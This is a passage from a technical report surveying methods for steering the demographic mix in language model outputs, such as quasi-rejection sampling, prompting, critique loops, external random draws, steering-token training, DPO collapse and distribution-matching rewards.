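| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 17% | 44% |
| 12.5 | 100% | 8% | 15% | 50% |
| 25 | 50% | 4% | 7% | 50% |

Below 12.5, the developer accepts a partial correction and discards less. Above 12.5, the extra rejections achieve nothing.

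Eikema and colleagues proved that the total variation distance between the output and the target is at most the total probability that the target assigns to texts whose ratio exceeds β. This bound can be very loose. At β = 10 in the table, every text about a woman has a ratio above β, so the bound is 0.5, but the actual distance is only 0.056. The developer can also estimate the distance and the acceptance rate for any β from one batch of drafts, before producing any output. These estimates can be too optimistic if the target includes a kind of text that the drafts almost never contain, because the developer can hardly tell from the batch that it is missing.

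Another version of the algorithm sets β automatically. The developer specifies a minimum acceptance rate, and the software raises β as far as that rate allows. Each time β increases, the software also discards previously accepted drafts that fail the stricter test.

The main alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one text and repeatedly proposes a replacement. Eikema and colleagues found that proposing small edits to the current text produced much worse results than quasi-rejection sampling for a similar amount of computation. The texts met the constraints less often and were less fluent and less varied. Proposing a completely new text each time worked better, but successive outputs were still not independent, and the method doesn't estimate how far they are from the target.

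### The biography experiment

Eikema and colleagues tested quasi-rejection sampling on the biography model. They wanted every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women. They took drafts from a version of the model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained, with partial success, to meet these two goals.

| Source of the texts | Drafts kept | Women | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | All | 7.5% | 1.8% |
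| Trained model | All | 27.3% | 69.0% |
| Trained model with quasi-rejection sampling | 1 in 10 | 44.8% | 99.7% |
| Trained model with quasi-rejection sampling | 1 in 1,000 | 49.5% | 99.8% |

The figures for quasi-rejection sampling are estimates from a million drafts. Eikema and colleagues checked such estimates by producing 50,000 texts at each of three acceptance rates, and the measured shares closely matched the estimated ones.

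Quasi-rejection sampling is nearly perfect when it keeps one draft in a thousand, but ordinary rejection sampling would need only about a third as many drafts and no further training. Women scientists are 0.14% of the base model's texts. Ordinary rejection sampling could meet both targets exactly by keeping all of these texts and an equal number of biographies of other scientists, for a total of 0.28% of drafts, or roughly one in 360. Quasi-rejection sampling is more attractive when it keeps one draft in ten. It then uses about 36 times fewer drafts than the exact method, but women's share is 5 points too low and the total variation distance from the target is 0.27.

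Much of that distance is unrelated to the shares. A developer who cared only about the shares could keep all of the trained model's biographies of women scientists and 40% of its biographies of other scientists. This would meet both targets exactly while keeping 39% of drafts. But the biographies of women scientists would still follow the trained model's distribution, which may be less varied than the base model's or differ from it in other ways. Quasi-rejection sampling discards more drafts because it also corrects these differences within each group.

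The labels in this experiment were crude. Software counted a biography as a scientist's if it contained at least one word from a list associated with the profession. One of the four sample biographies in the paper is about a writer, translator and philosopher who specialises in the history of show business. The 99.8% figure is therefore the share of texts that passed the word test, and the true share of scientists is probably lower.

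Drawing drafts from a trained model helps more when the base model rarely produces the wanted texts. Kruszewski and colleagues wanted every text from the small GPT-2 model to contain the word "amazing". After training, 57% did, and the target's KL divergence from the trained model was 1.47 nats. Quasi-rejection sampling then kept 10% of the trained model's drafts, which raised the figure to 100% and cut the divergence to 0.08 nats. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered the base model's own text for the same word, they kept 4,600 of a million texts (about 0.5%).

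Prompts can also provide better drafts without any training. Eikema and colleagues wanted texts containing "Wikileaks", which GPT-2 writes in roughly one text in 10,000. They generated drafts with five prompts, such as one that introduced a list of facts about Wikileaks, and used quasi-rejection sampling to bring the results closer to what the model writes without a prompt. Some prompts worked much better than others, and the trained model gave better drafts than any of them. To use this method, the developer must be able to calculate each draft's probability with and without the prompt.

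### Which uses can bear the cost

The extra computation is easiest to justify when a developer generates a collection once and uses it many times, such as a set of fictional biographies for training or testing another model. Producing 10,000 biographies with an even split takes about 68,000 drafts from the base model. Many of these can be short, because the software can reject a draft after its opening sentence if that sentence shows who the biography is about.

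Generation takes longer when fewer drafts are accepted. In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues needed about 48 hours to generate a million texts with GPT-2. At that speed, producing 1,000 finished biographies would take about 20 minutes if one draft in 6.8 were accepted, and 48 hours if one in 1,000 were. Newer hardware is faster, but at the lower rate the developer must still generate an average of 1,000 drafts for each one kept.

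With a chatbot, rejecting drafts also keeps the user waiting. The software can write several drafts at once, but it needs 19 to have a 95% chance that at least one is kept. If the developer sets a limit of 10 drafts and returns the last one when none is kept, women's share is 40% instead of 50%. This happens because the sampler always keeps biographies of women, so a draft returned this way is never about a woman.

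The right λ also depends on the base model's share for each prompt, and chatbots constantly receive prompts for which nobody has measured it. The software can instead choose the group first, at random with the target probabilities, and then generate drafts until one fits. This produces the same distribution as the tilt without requiring the base share. It takes an average of 7.3 drafts for the biography model, slightly more than rejection sampling. The software still has to recognise prompts that already specify the person's gender. Otherwise, it could choose a woman for a request about somebody's father and generate drafts indefinitely.

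A user who asks for one biography sees only one sample, whatever method the developer uses. That user may wait several times as long for a correction that is visible only across many outputs.

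## Does asking the model for the right mix work?

The easiest correction is to tell the model what mix to produce. A developer could add a line such as "make half of the doctors in your stories women" to the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. This can work well when the model writes many stories in one reply, but it is much less reliable when each reply contains one story, which is how people usually use a chatbot.

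If a model writes 20 stories in one reply, it can use the later stories to balance the earlier ones, which are still in its context. If 20 users each ask for one story, the model runs separately for each request, without access to the other stories. The instruction then works only if it brings the probability of writing about a woman close to 50% in every run.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

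In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with very simple choices. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and ran the prompt 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The instruction changed which answer the model gave but didn't produce a mix.

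Raising the temperature can't fix this. With the 70/30 instruction, the model gave A about 2.5 million times the probability of B. Producing the requested split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The researchers then tried ten prompts on five tasks. The table shows the average total variation distance from the requested distribution and the result for a fair coin, the task most like "make half of them women". A perfect score on the coin task is 50%.

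| Prompt | Average distance, five tasks | More common side of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 | 97.5% |
| Report of the model's measured skew | 0.47 | 80.5% |
| Warning about this kind of bias | 0.52 | 100% |
| 20 example answers in the right mix | 0.50 | 98.5% |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 | 61% |
| Instructions for a sampling algorithm | 0.48 | 93.5% |
| Request for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 | 54.5% |
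| Request for the percentages, with software making the draws | 0.03 | 52% |

The two prompts left out of the table, which reworded the request, did no better on average than the other prompts that asked for one answer at a time. The sampling algorithm failed because it needs a random number, and the model had to make one up. For the 70/30 task, the numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, all below the 0.7 cutoff, so the algorithm always chose A.

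In the last row, the prompt gave the percentages, so the model only had to repeat them. A survey experiment is a better test of what a model can describe. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, with a separate call for each person. The combined answers were 0.46 away from the real ones. A single call that asked for the percentage giving each answer came within 0.22, even though the prompt did not contain those percentages.

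Training models to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. In three model families, the average distance was 0.19 or 0.20 before this training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. The versions without this training needed a different prompt format, which could have explained the gap, but the same pattern appeared in a further test of two families with a fixed prompt.

Newer models vary widely. On the fair coin, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave the same side, while DeepSeek V3.2 favored one side 95.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 69.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash 55.5%, which is close to fair. All four did well when asked for a list.

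Single letters and coin tosses are an extreme case. A story involves many random choices before the main character's gender is set, so the gender may vary more. When Jang and colleagues asked an open question about a person's occupation, one small Llama model's answers were about as varied as an even choice among 46 occupations. For a Qwen model of similar size, the equivalent number was two.

### Instructions in longer texts

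Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, found a similar gap between how models describe gender patterns and the scripts and other media they generate. They surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models answered the same question and wrote media about a person doing each job or task. The direct answers broadly matched the survey, but the generated protagonists were more often men than those answers implied. The shift was large in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not statistically significant when prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria were in English.

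Instructions meant to reduce this skew moved the results in the right direction, but some of the most intuitive wordings produced too many women, and reducing the skew made the results match the local survey less well. A developer can therefore use an instruction to raise or lower a group's share, but has little control over the final share. Tests by Zheng and colleagues suggest that the same words can also have opposite effects on different models.

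### Asking for several answers at once

Since lists work, it may also work to ask the model for several answers and show the user one of them. The best-known version is *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which prompts the model to sample five responses at random from the full range of possible responses and give each a numerical probability. Another version requires each response to have a probability below 10%, which makes the results more unusual.

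Their explanation starts with the people who rate outputs during preference tuning. In one set of ratings, people gave higher scores to more typical text even when two responses were equally correct. Zhang and colleagues show that tuning on such ratings acts like a lower temperature, raising each response's original probability to a power γ. Here γ = 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is again how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. If a model originally wrote 40% of its doctors as women, a γ of 5 would reduce that share to 12%.

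A request for one story then yields the most typical story, while a request for a distribution should yield the most typical distribution. Zhang and colleagues argue that this distribution is close to the one the model learned in pretraining. To test this, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states with probabilities. Its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were within 0.12 nats of the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. When asked directly for one state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

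In creative writing, the method increased a measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Human raters saw a smaller increase in how much the stories differed, with the average rating rising from 2.74 to 3.06 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The basic version lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

The main problem with using this method to correct a group's share is that it aims to restore the share the model had learned, rather than reach a chosen target. If it worked perfectly in the example above, women's share would return to 40%, whether the target was 50% or 30%. A biography model that had learned to write about women 7.4% of the time would still do so. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments also measured general variety rather than the share of any demographic group.

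Asking the model to state a probability for each answer may not add much to asking for an ordinary list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left this method, Verbalized Sampling, out of its main comparison because it did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. It reports that when GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. The method can also produce repetitive details. *Synonymix* (2026) used it to write life stories for invented people, and details such as a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor kept recurring.

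Any list method also needs software to choose which answer the user gets. Jang and colleagues found that their lists of 20 coin tosses came in the same order every time, alternating between heads and tails. A chatbot that always showed the first item would be as skewed as before. If it wrote one story about a woman and one about a man, and software picked between them at random, 50% of the stories shown would be about women, but the model would have to write twice as much text for each request.

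### Critiques and votes

An older approach asks the model to criticise its own answer. Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, worked with Google's Flan-PaLM and prompts such as "Can you name some CEOs?", covering 105 professions. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes five critiques of how the answer lacks diversity.
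3. It reads all the critiques and writes five revised answers.
4. It votes on which revision is the most diverse and best answers the question, and the software returns the winner.

The measure of diversity was the entropy of the people named in each answer. For gender, this is 0 bits if everyone is a man and 1 bit if half are women. The average was 0.02 before any intervention and 0.03 when the prompt simply asked for diversity. The critique method raised it to 0.33, or to 0.49 when the prompt included five worked examples. A list with one woman in ten people has an entropy of 0.47, so the best result was still far from an even split.

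The gains for ethnicity were larger. Entropy rose from 0.04 to 0.76 with the critique method and to 1.08 with the worked examples added. Ordinary prompting with five example questions and answers reached 0.77, so on this measure the critiques alone did no better than the examples alone.

Part of the improvement came from the model naming people more often. Flan-PaLM originally named people in response to only 26% of the prompts, and Lahoti and colleagues gave the other responses a diversity score of zero. The critique method raised the share of responses that named people to 93%. Among those responses, gender entropy rose from roughly 0.08 to 0.35 bits, a clear gain but smaller than the overall one.

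The method makes each list more varied but does not aim for a stated share of each group, and there is nothing to balance in a story with one character. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) reused the same prompts and also measured entropy, so a high score there does not show that a model met a chosen target either.

### Feeding back the model's explanations

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* added information about the model's measured skew. The researchers had three models write 24 stories in one reply for each of 25 occupational groups, then counted the characters by gender and ethnicity. They showed each model its counts and asked it to explain the distribution. They then asked for 24 new stories in "equal and balanced" proportions and included the explanation in the prompt. For comparison, they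 also asked for equal and balanced proportions without including an explanation.

The gender results were mixed. The table gives the percentage of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Original prompt | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

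The explanation helped Claude, but Llama did better without it. GPT-4 Turbo ended up worse than it started, with too many women in every group that was not evenly split. The original totals were already close to even, so there was little to correct overall.

The method did better for ethnicity, where the initial gaps were larger. The researchers aimed for 25% each of characters of European, African, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian or Pacific Islander descent. All three models had tended to write too many Asian or Pacific Islander characters. Dividing each group by gender gives eight groups with a target of 12.5% each. In Claude's stories, the average shares of these eight groups ranged from about 6% to 23% with the plain request for balance, and from 9% to 16% with the explanation. Llama improved by a similar amount. GPT-4 Turbo improved much less, and its largest group was still at about 23%.

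Some of the improvement in the eight groups may have come from the wording of the final prompt rather than from the explanation. The final prompt also specified balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the plain request for balance did not. The explanations were not always informative either. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation for its skewed counts was a deliberate effort to be diverse.

These results come only from batches of 24 stories. Stories in a batch were typically one to three sentences long, while a request for a single story often produced more than 800 words. The researchers suggest that the method could work for single stories, but they did not test this.

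### Drawing the group outside the model

The simplest alternative is to leave the random choice to ordinary software. Suppose a developer wants 49% of the doctors in a chatbot's stories to be women, 49% men and 2% non-binary people, and a user asks for a story about a doctor:

1. Software checks that the request leaves the doctor's gender open.
2. A random number generator returns a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.49 means a woman, from 0.49 to 0.98 a man, and anything higher a non-binary person.
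3. If the number is 0.31, the software adds "The doctor is a woman" to the request.
4. The model writes the story.

Over 1,000 such requests, the number of women will be between about 459 and 521 in 95% of cases. This method works without knowing the model's original share, as does choosing a group and then discarding drafts until one fits. But it needs only one draft per story instead of several. The model has to follow the added sentence, however. If it wrote about a man in 2% of the cases where the software asked for a woman, women's share would fall by about one percentage point.

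Researchers already use this approach to create simulated people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) drew 1,000 profiles from a source in which 51.1% of adults were women. Women made up 52.8% of the sample, a difference within ordinary sampling error. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, fixed the number of simulated users at each level of risk and assigned their other traits at random, independently of one another. To simulate a realistic population, a developer would have to draw related traits such as age and marital status together, or the sample would contain too many widowed 20-year-olds.

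A developer who knows the size of a batch in advance can use quotas instead of random draws. *Who Defines Fairness?* does this for images by multiplying each group's target by the number of images and rounding to a whole number. This removes sampling error for large groups but can leave small groups out entirely. With batches of 20, a target of 2% comes to 0.4 images, which rounds to zero in every batch.

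Deciding which requests leave the group open is harder than drawing a group at random. A request may concern a real person, or continue a story whose main character already has a gender. Suppose a chatbot gets a million story requests, and 60% of them already establish the character's gender. If the software fails to detect this in 1% of those cases, it would add a random gender to 6,000 requests, and about 3,000 of the resulting characters would contradict the request.

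The image system in *Who Defines Fairness?* solves only part of this problem. It uses a language model to look for population statistics that fit the request, and if there are none, as with "a happy person", it uses a default target. This step doesn't check whether the user has already specified a group. Lahoti and colleagues tested whether methods respect that choice, using requests such as one for female musicians. Prompting with five ordinary examples was the most likely to ignore the restriction, while the critique method largely respected it and still varied the musicians' ethnicity.

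Naming a group can also change how the model portrays it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked models to describe themselves as members of different groups. Descriptions by non-binary characters were the least varied and contained the most "marked" words, words that distinguish one group's descriptions from those of others. Descriptions by male characters were among the most varied. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) studied survey answers and found that assigning a model a demographic identity often reduced its answers to a single stereotypical response.

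A random draw can therefore give non-binary doctors exactly 2% of the stories and make those stories nearly identical. A developer can check for this by comparing stories where the prompt named the group with stories where the model chose it unprompted. For the rarest groups, there may be too few stories of the second kind to compare.

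## Can a model learn to draw groups at a stated rate?

A random number generator gives exact shares, but the software must be given the right rate for every request. Training could instead build the rates into the model, so that a plain request for a doctor produces a woman with the intended probability. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tried this with occupations in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. After training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters came within about 5 to 11 percentage points of the target shares, though only when they answered a direct question about a worker's gender.

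### Steering tokens

The method splits each response into a choice of group and a text that matches it. Each group has its own steering token, such as "0" for one gender and "1" for the other. To answer a prompt:

1. Software reads the probabilities that the model gives to the steering tokens and rescales them to add up to one.
2. It draws one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the prompt.
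3. The model writes the rest of the response.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had used a similar design for opinions in *No Preference Left Behind*. For example, their model first drew a star rating for a film and then wrote a review to justify it.

Jiang and colleagues train the model with two losses added together. The first is a KL divergence that sets the rate at which the model chooses each token:

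L = Σ t(g) × ln[t(g) ÷ P(g)]

Here t(g) is the target share of group g, P(g) is the probability of its token, and the sum runs over the groups. The loss is zero when each token's probability equals its group's target share.

The second loss is meant to make the text agree with the token. It comes from Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a preference-tuning method that labels each response as desirable or undesirable instead of ranking pairs of responses. Training raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones, relative to the original model.

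The researchers built the training data from 100 responses per occupation in the target proportions. For a target of 99% men, 99 responses were about men. Each response, with its group's token in front, was a desirable example. The matching undesirable example had another group's token, followed by text about that other group. This is an odd way to teach a model to match its text to the token, because the two also match in the undesirable examples. The training data never includes a mismatch, such as a woman's token followed by text about a man, marked as wrong.

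### Results on short answers

The main test used 100 wordings of the question "What is the gender of the [occupation]?" for each of 25 UK and 14 US occupations. One set of targets came from workforce statistics and the other was an even split. With two genders, the mean absolute error is the gap between women's share and its target, averaged over occupations. The table gives this error in percentage points, with the UK result before the US one.

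| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, workforce target | Qwen2.5-7B, even target | Llama-3.1-8B, workforce target | Llama-3.1-8B, even target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.2, 13.0 | 30.8, 30.6 | 14.6, 13.1 | 34.2, 35.6 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 20.9, 23.1 | 33.1, 40.9 | 22.0, 22.9 | 20.3, 23.7 |
| Instruction tuning | 14.4, 24.7 | 8.0, 5.1 | 12.9, 14.7 | 5.2, 4.9 |
| DPO | 19.3, 17.7 | 50.0, 50.0 | 17.8, 14.7 | 50.0, 50.0 |
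| Steering tokens | 9.3, 8.6 | 4.6, 6.1 | 11.4, 10.8 | 7.6, 9.1 |

Stating the target in the prompt mostly made the results worse. Instruction tuning, which here means ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses without steering tokens, was enough for an even split, where it beat steering tokens on Llama and came close to them on Qwen. Qwen's best result, 4.6 points, is barely above the four points that chance alone would produce with 100 answers.

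Steering tokens have a clearer advantage with workforce targets. Instruction tuning hardly helped there, and on the US occupations it nearly doubled Qwen's error, even though the training answers had the right proportions. It is not clear why. Women, for example, are 21% of US software developers, but they made up 8% of the answers before training and 2% after instruction tuning.

Jiang and colleagues also tried an even split among five racial categories. Qwen's mean absolute error fell from 0.319 to 0.111, but this measure shrinks as categories are added, so the result is weaker than it looks. The worst possible error with five equal categories is 0.32, so the untrained model gave nearly every worker in a given occupation the same race. After training, 28% of the answers would still need to change category to match the target, compared with about 5% for gender.

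"What is the gender of the nurse?" is also an odd prompt for a model meant to write stories, and on full stories the method controlled gender no better than the alternatives.

A developer who knows the target rates doesn't need the model to learn them. Software already draws the steering token in step 2, so it could draw the token at those rates and remove any error in the token's probability. Learning the rates is worthwhile only if the model can then supply sensible rates for requests that nobody has listed.

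### What each loss contributes

In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a method one at a time to see which matter. These are the errors for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

| Version | UK workforce | UK even | US workforce | US even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 9 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| KL loss only | 12 | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| KTO loss only | 19 | 50 | 28 | 8 |
| KL loss, with DPO in place of KTO | 18 | 26 | 19 | 50 |

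The KL loss alone does as well as the full method on even targets. KTO makes a large difference only for the US workforce, where adding it cuts the error from 28 points to 9. With the smaller Qwen model, the largest drop in error is for the UK workforce, from 30 points to 8.

One possible reason is that mismatches between token and text cancel out when the target is an even split. Suppose the text contradicts the token in 20% of responses, whichever token came first. If half the tokens are for women, half the texts will still be about women. But if 90% of the tokens are for men, only 74% of the texts will be about men (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), an error of 16 points. The ablation results don't include how often token and text disagreed, so this is a guess.

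### Why DPO failed

The largest possible error on an even target is 50 points, which an occupation reaches when all its answers name the same gender and women's share is 0% or 100%. The average over occupations can be 50 only if every occupation is at that maximum, and Jiang and colleagues report no spread between occupations. The model therefore gave all nurses one gender and all engineers one gender, although the score doesn't show which gender each occupation had.

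This reading assumes that every answer named a gender. If none did, both shares would be zero, and the average of the two 50-point gaps would again be 50. Jiang and colleagues take the score to mean that the model converged on one gender.

The theory only partly supports their conclusion that preference tuning pushes a model towards a single best response, which is incompatible with a target mix. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) shows that when a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point, the distribution that maximises reward is an exponential tilt. In this tilt, each response's reward divided by the strength of the penalty, β, replaces the weighted features.

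Probability is still spread over many responses unless the penalty weight β is very small. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to reach this optimum directly from pairs of responses. For each pair, the loss is

−ln σ(β × Δ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and Δ is how far training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one.

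With a workforce target, the theory does predict collapse, because DPO amplifies majority preferences. If men are 90% of an occupation, the answer "man" is preferred in 90% of the pairs, and training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that answer by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The model would always answer "man", and its error would be 10 points, the share of women it left out. This fits the moderate errors in the table and the result for software developers, none of whom were women after DPO.

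Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern in other data. During DPO, the model increasingly favoured the majority's preferred responses, while its preferences on the minority's pairs started out wrong and got worse. This follows from the loss when two groups have opposite preferences, because raising Δ for one pair lowers it equally for the reversed pair.

With an even target, though, each gender is preferred in half the pairs, and the average loss is lowest when Δ is zero, so DPO should leave the odds unchanged. For Qwen, that would mean an error of about 31 points if DPO started from the untrained model, and probably a much smaller one if it started from the model after the two earlier rounds of instruction tuning. Neither starting point would give an error of 50 points.

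A better explanation for the even target is that DPO does little to prevent collapse. If a model starts at 50% women and drifts to 99%, its average loss with β = 0.1 rises only from 0.693 to 0.719, so a small disturbance during training could outweigh the pull back towards the middle. The ablation also points to instability. With the same model and even target, KTO on its own gave an error of 50 points for UK occupations but 8 for US ones. An objective that always pushed the model towards a single answer would not produce such different results. Jiang and colleagues did not track the shares during training, which would have helped to settle the question.

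Papers on reinforcement learning also disagree about what causes collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts that goal. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* treats the penalty as part of the cause, because the reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target distribution of training.

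### A second failure of DPO

Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, also found that DPO failed where supervised fine-tuning succeeded, but on a different kind of task. Each model had to complete a sentence such as "The nurse was" using at least one "agentic" word, such as "confident", and one "communal" word, such as "caring". In this report's terms, this is a pointwise constraint on portrayal. The study counted these trait words and did not measure any group's share.

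After Mahesh trained Llama-3.1-8B on 750 balanced sentences, 99.87% of its completions had both kinds of word. After DPO training on 750 pairs, each ranking a balanced sentence above an unbalanced one, about 4.5% did. Mahesh argues that preferences can rank sentences but can't specify that two things must appear together.

That conclusion is too strong. A reward of 1 for sentences with both kinds of word and 0 for all others expresses the requirement exactly. The choice of pairs may matter more. Two thirds of the DPO model's sentences had no trait words, while Mahesh's example of a rejected sentence has several agentic ones. If the other rejected sentences were similar, the model was trained to prefer balanced sentences over lopsided ones but not over neutral ones, which it kept writing. The comparison also favoured supervised training, which used a learning rate four times as high and sentences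 built from just 18 templates.

The two failures are opposites. Jiang and colleagues' models converged on one answer when they should have kept giving two, and Mahesh's model rarely gave the answer that was preferred in every comparison. In both cases, the training loss depends only on the relative probability of the two texts in each pair. It doesn't control how much probability the model gives to all other texts, and it doesn't include a target share for the model to reach.

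### Training on whole distributions

A developer can also train a model in the general skill of random choice and hope that it carries over to people. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, started this line of work. (They are a separate team from the one behind Verbalized Sampling.) Their loss lists the acceptable answers and weights each one's negative log probability by its target probability:

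L = −Σ t(y) × ln p(y)

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence from the target to the model, which Jiang and colleagues later applied to steering tokens. When asked for a random number from one to ten, Llama-2-13B chose five more than 60% of the time before this training and chose nearly uniformly afterward.

When a task had too many possible answers to list, the researchers trained the model on about 200 examples instead of the full distribution. After training on 200 baby names, Llama-2 was asked for 1,000. It produced 490 different names, up from 129, and most of its output was not in the training list. Models trained on five kinds of random choice, such as numbers and fruits, also gave more varied answers on a sixth kind that was not in their training.

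This study did measure gender. Llama-2 wrote 1,000 short biographies of fictional notable people, filling in fields for name, gender, birth date, birthplace, profession and achievements.

| Training | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 966 | 13 | 17 |
| Unrelated random choices | 762 | 189 | 31 |
| 210 sets of balanced personal details | 487 | 478 | 34 |

Unlike the GPT-2 biography model, this one wrote about too many women. Training on general random-choice tasks reduced the excess, but women still made up 76% of the people it described. The split came close to even only after training on biographical details, with genders, birth years and birthplaces in roughly equal numbers. The model still wrote varied descriptions of achievements, although the training sets contained none.

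This is probably the most encouraging result for correcting shares through training, but the test was easy in one respect, because the model had to state a gender near the start of a fixed form, much as it would choose a steering token. A story has no gender field, and the character's gender may follow from a name or a stereotype several sentences in.

### Soft and hard targets

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to many mathematical distributions. They asked models for single random numbers from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean, and compared two ways of training.

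Soft-target training gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the valid answers are 12, 17 and 30, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 half the time and 3 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with a probability of 40% and 7 with a probability of 60%. At each position, the loss is the KL divergence from these probabilities to the model's.

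Hard-target training draws random answers from the target distribution and uses them for ordinary fine-tuning. Each example shows only one outcome, but over many draws the model learns the same probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues gave this method about ten times as many training steps as the other. When both methods had the same number of steps, their results were statistically indistinguishable. So a developer who can't list the valid outputs loses little by fine-tuning on a well-chosen sample.

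They trained 12 models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. On distributions absent from the training data, the error typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its original value. They also ran the 2024 method on their benchmark, where it improved three of the four models tested but left the KL divergence from the target 2.7 to 5.7 times as high as their own training did.

Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. The researchers repeated each of 102 requests, such as one for a random city or name, 100 times. For Qwen3-14B, the proportion of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% with soft targets and 36% with hard ones. The proportion rose significantly for eight of the 12 models and fell for three, including both Llama models.

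Another test is closer to choosing a character inside a longer text. The models wrote medical exam questions with four options, and the correct answer was supposed to appear equally often in each position. Most models got closer to an even spread, but seven of them wrote fewer usable questions after soft-target training. Both kinds of training also tended to make the models worse at arithmetic.

The study's main tests did not count demographic groups, and a model could use hundreds of different names that are nearly all women's.

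### Rewards that change with the current share

Reinforcement learning normally gives a response the same reward no matter how often the model has produced it. If stories about women get a higher reward, the model can keep increasing its reward by writing more of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so the reward for an outcome falls as it becomes more common.

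In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) designed a reward for matching a stated distribution. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a batch of answers to one prompt, scores each answer, and raises the probability of those that score above the batch average. Scoring the whole batch on how well it matches the target doesn't work, because every answer gets the same score and none is above average.

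Their solution, the witness advantage, scores each answer separately:

reward = 2 × (target share of this outcome − its share among the other answers in the batch)

For example, a batch of 64 stories might have 10 about women and 54 about men, with a target of half each. For a story about a woman, nine of the other 63 are also about women, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.143), or 0.71. For a story about a man, 53 of the other 63 are also about men, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.841), or −0.68. Training therefore makes stories about women more likely. Once the batch has 32 of each, every story gets the same reward, and training no longer shifts the model toward either group. If women were over-represented, the same method would give stories about women the negative reward and stories about men the positive one.

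Arabi and colleagues proved that, before GRPO subtracts the batch average, the expected training step reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target as directly as possible. They compare each answer only with the others, because including the answer itself would push the model towards fewer outcomes.

They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B with prompts that named a distribution and asked for one draw. They measured error as the total variation distance minus the amount that sampling noise would produce. On 100 targets from five unfamiliar types of distribution, the error was 0.589 before training and 0.376 after. Verbalized Sampling reached 0.518, and the best temperature for each target, chosen using the correct answers, reached 0.478. Training on the target probabilities with the 2024 loss came close, at 0.406, and did better than the witness advantage on familiar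 types of distribution. But it cut the model's score on an instruction-following test by 23 points, while the witness advantage left the score about the same.

The remaining errors can be large for rare outcomes. The untrained model gave heads a 67.8% probability for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced this to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the stated rate.

Rare groups would face the same difficulty. A model that already wrote about Pacific Islanders at their 0.19% share of the US population would leave them out of 89% of batches of 64, so training would seldom have an example to reward. Subtracting the batch average also slightly biases training towards common outcomes. Arabi and colleagues show that this shifts the best achievable distribution by at most 1.6 percentage points, which is small relative to women's share but could eliminate a group at 0.19%.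 Larger batches reduce both problems but take more compute to generate.

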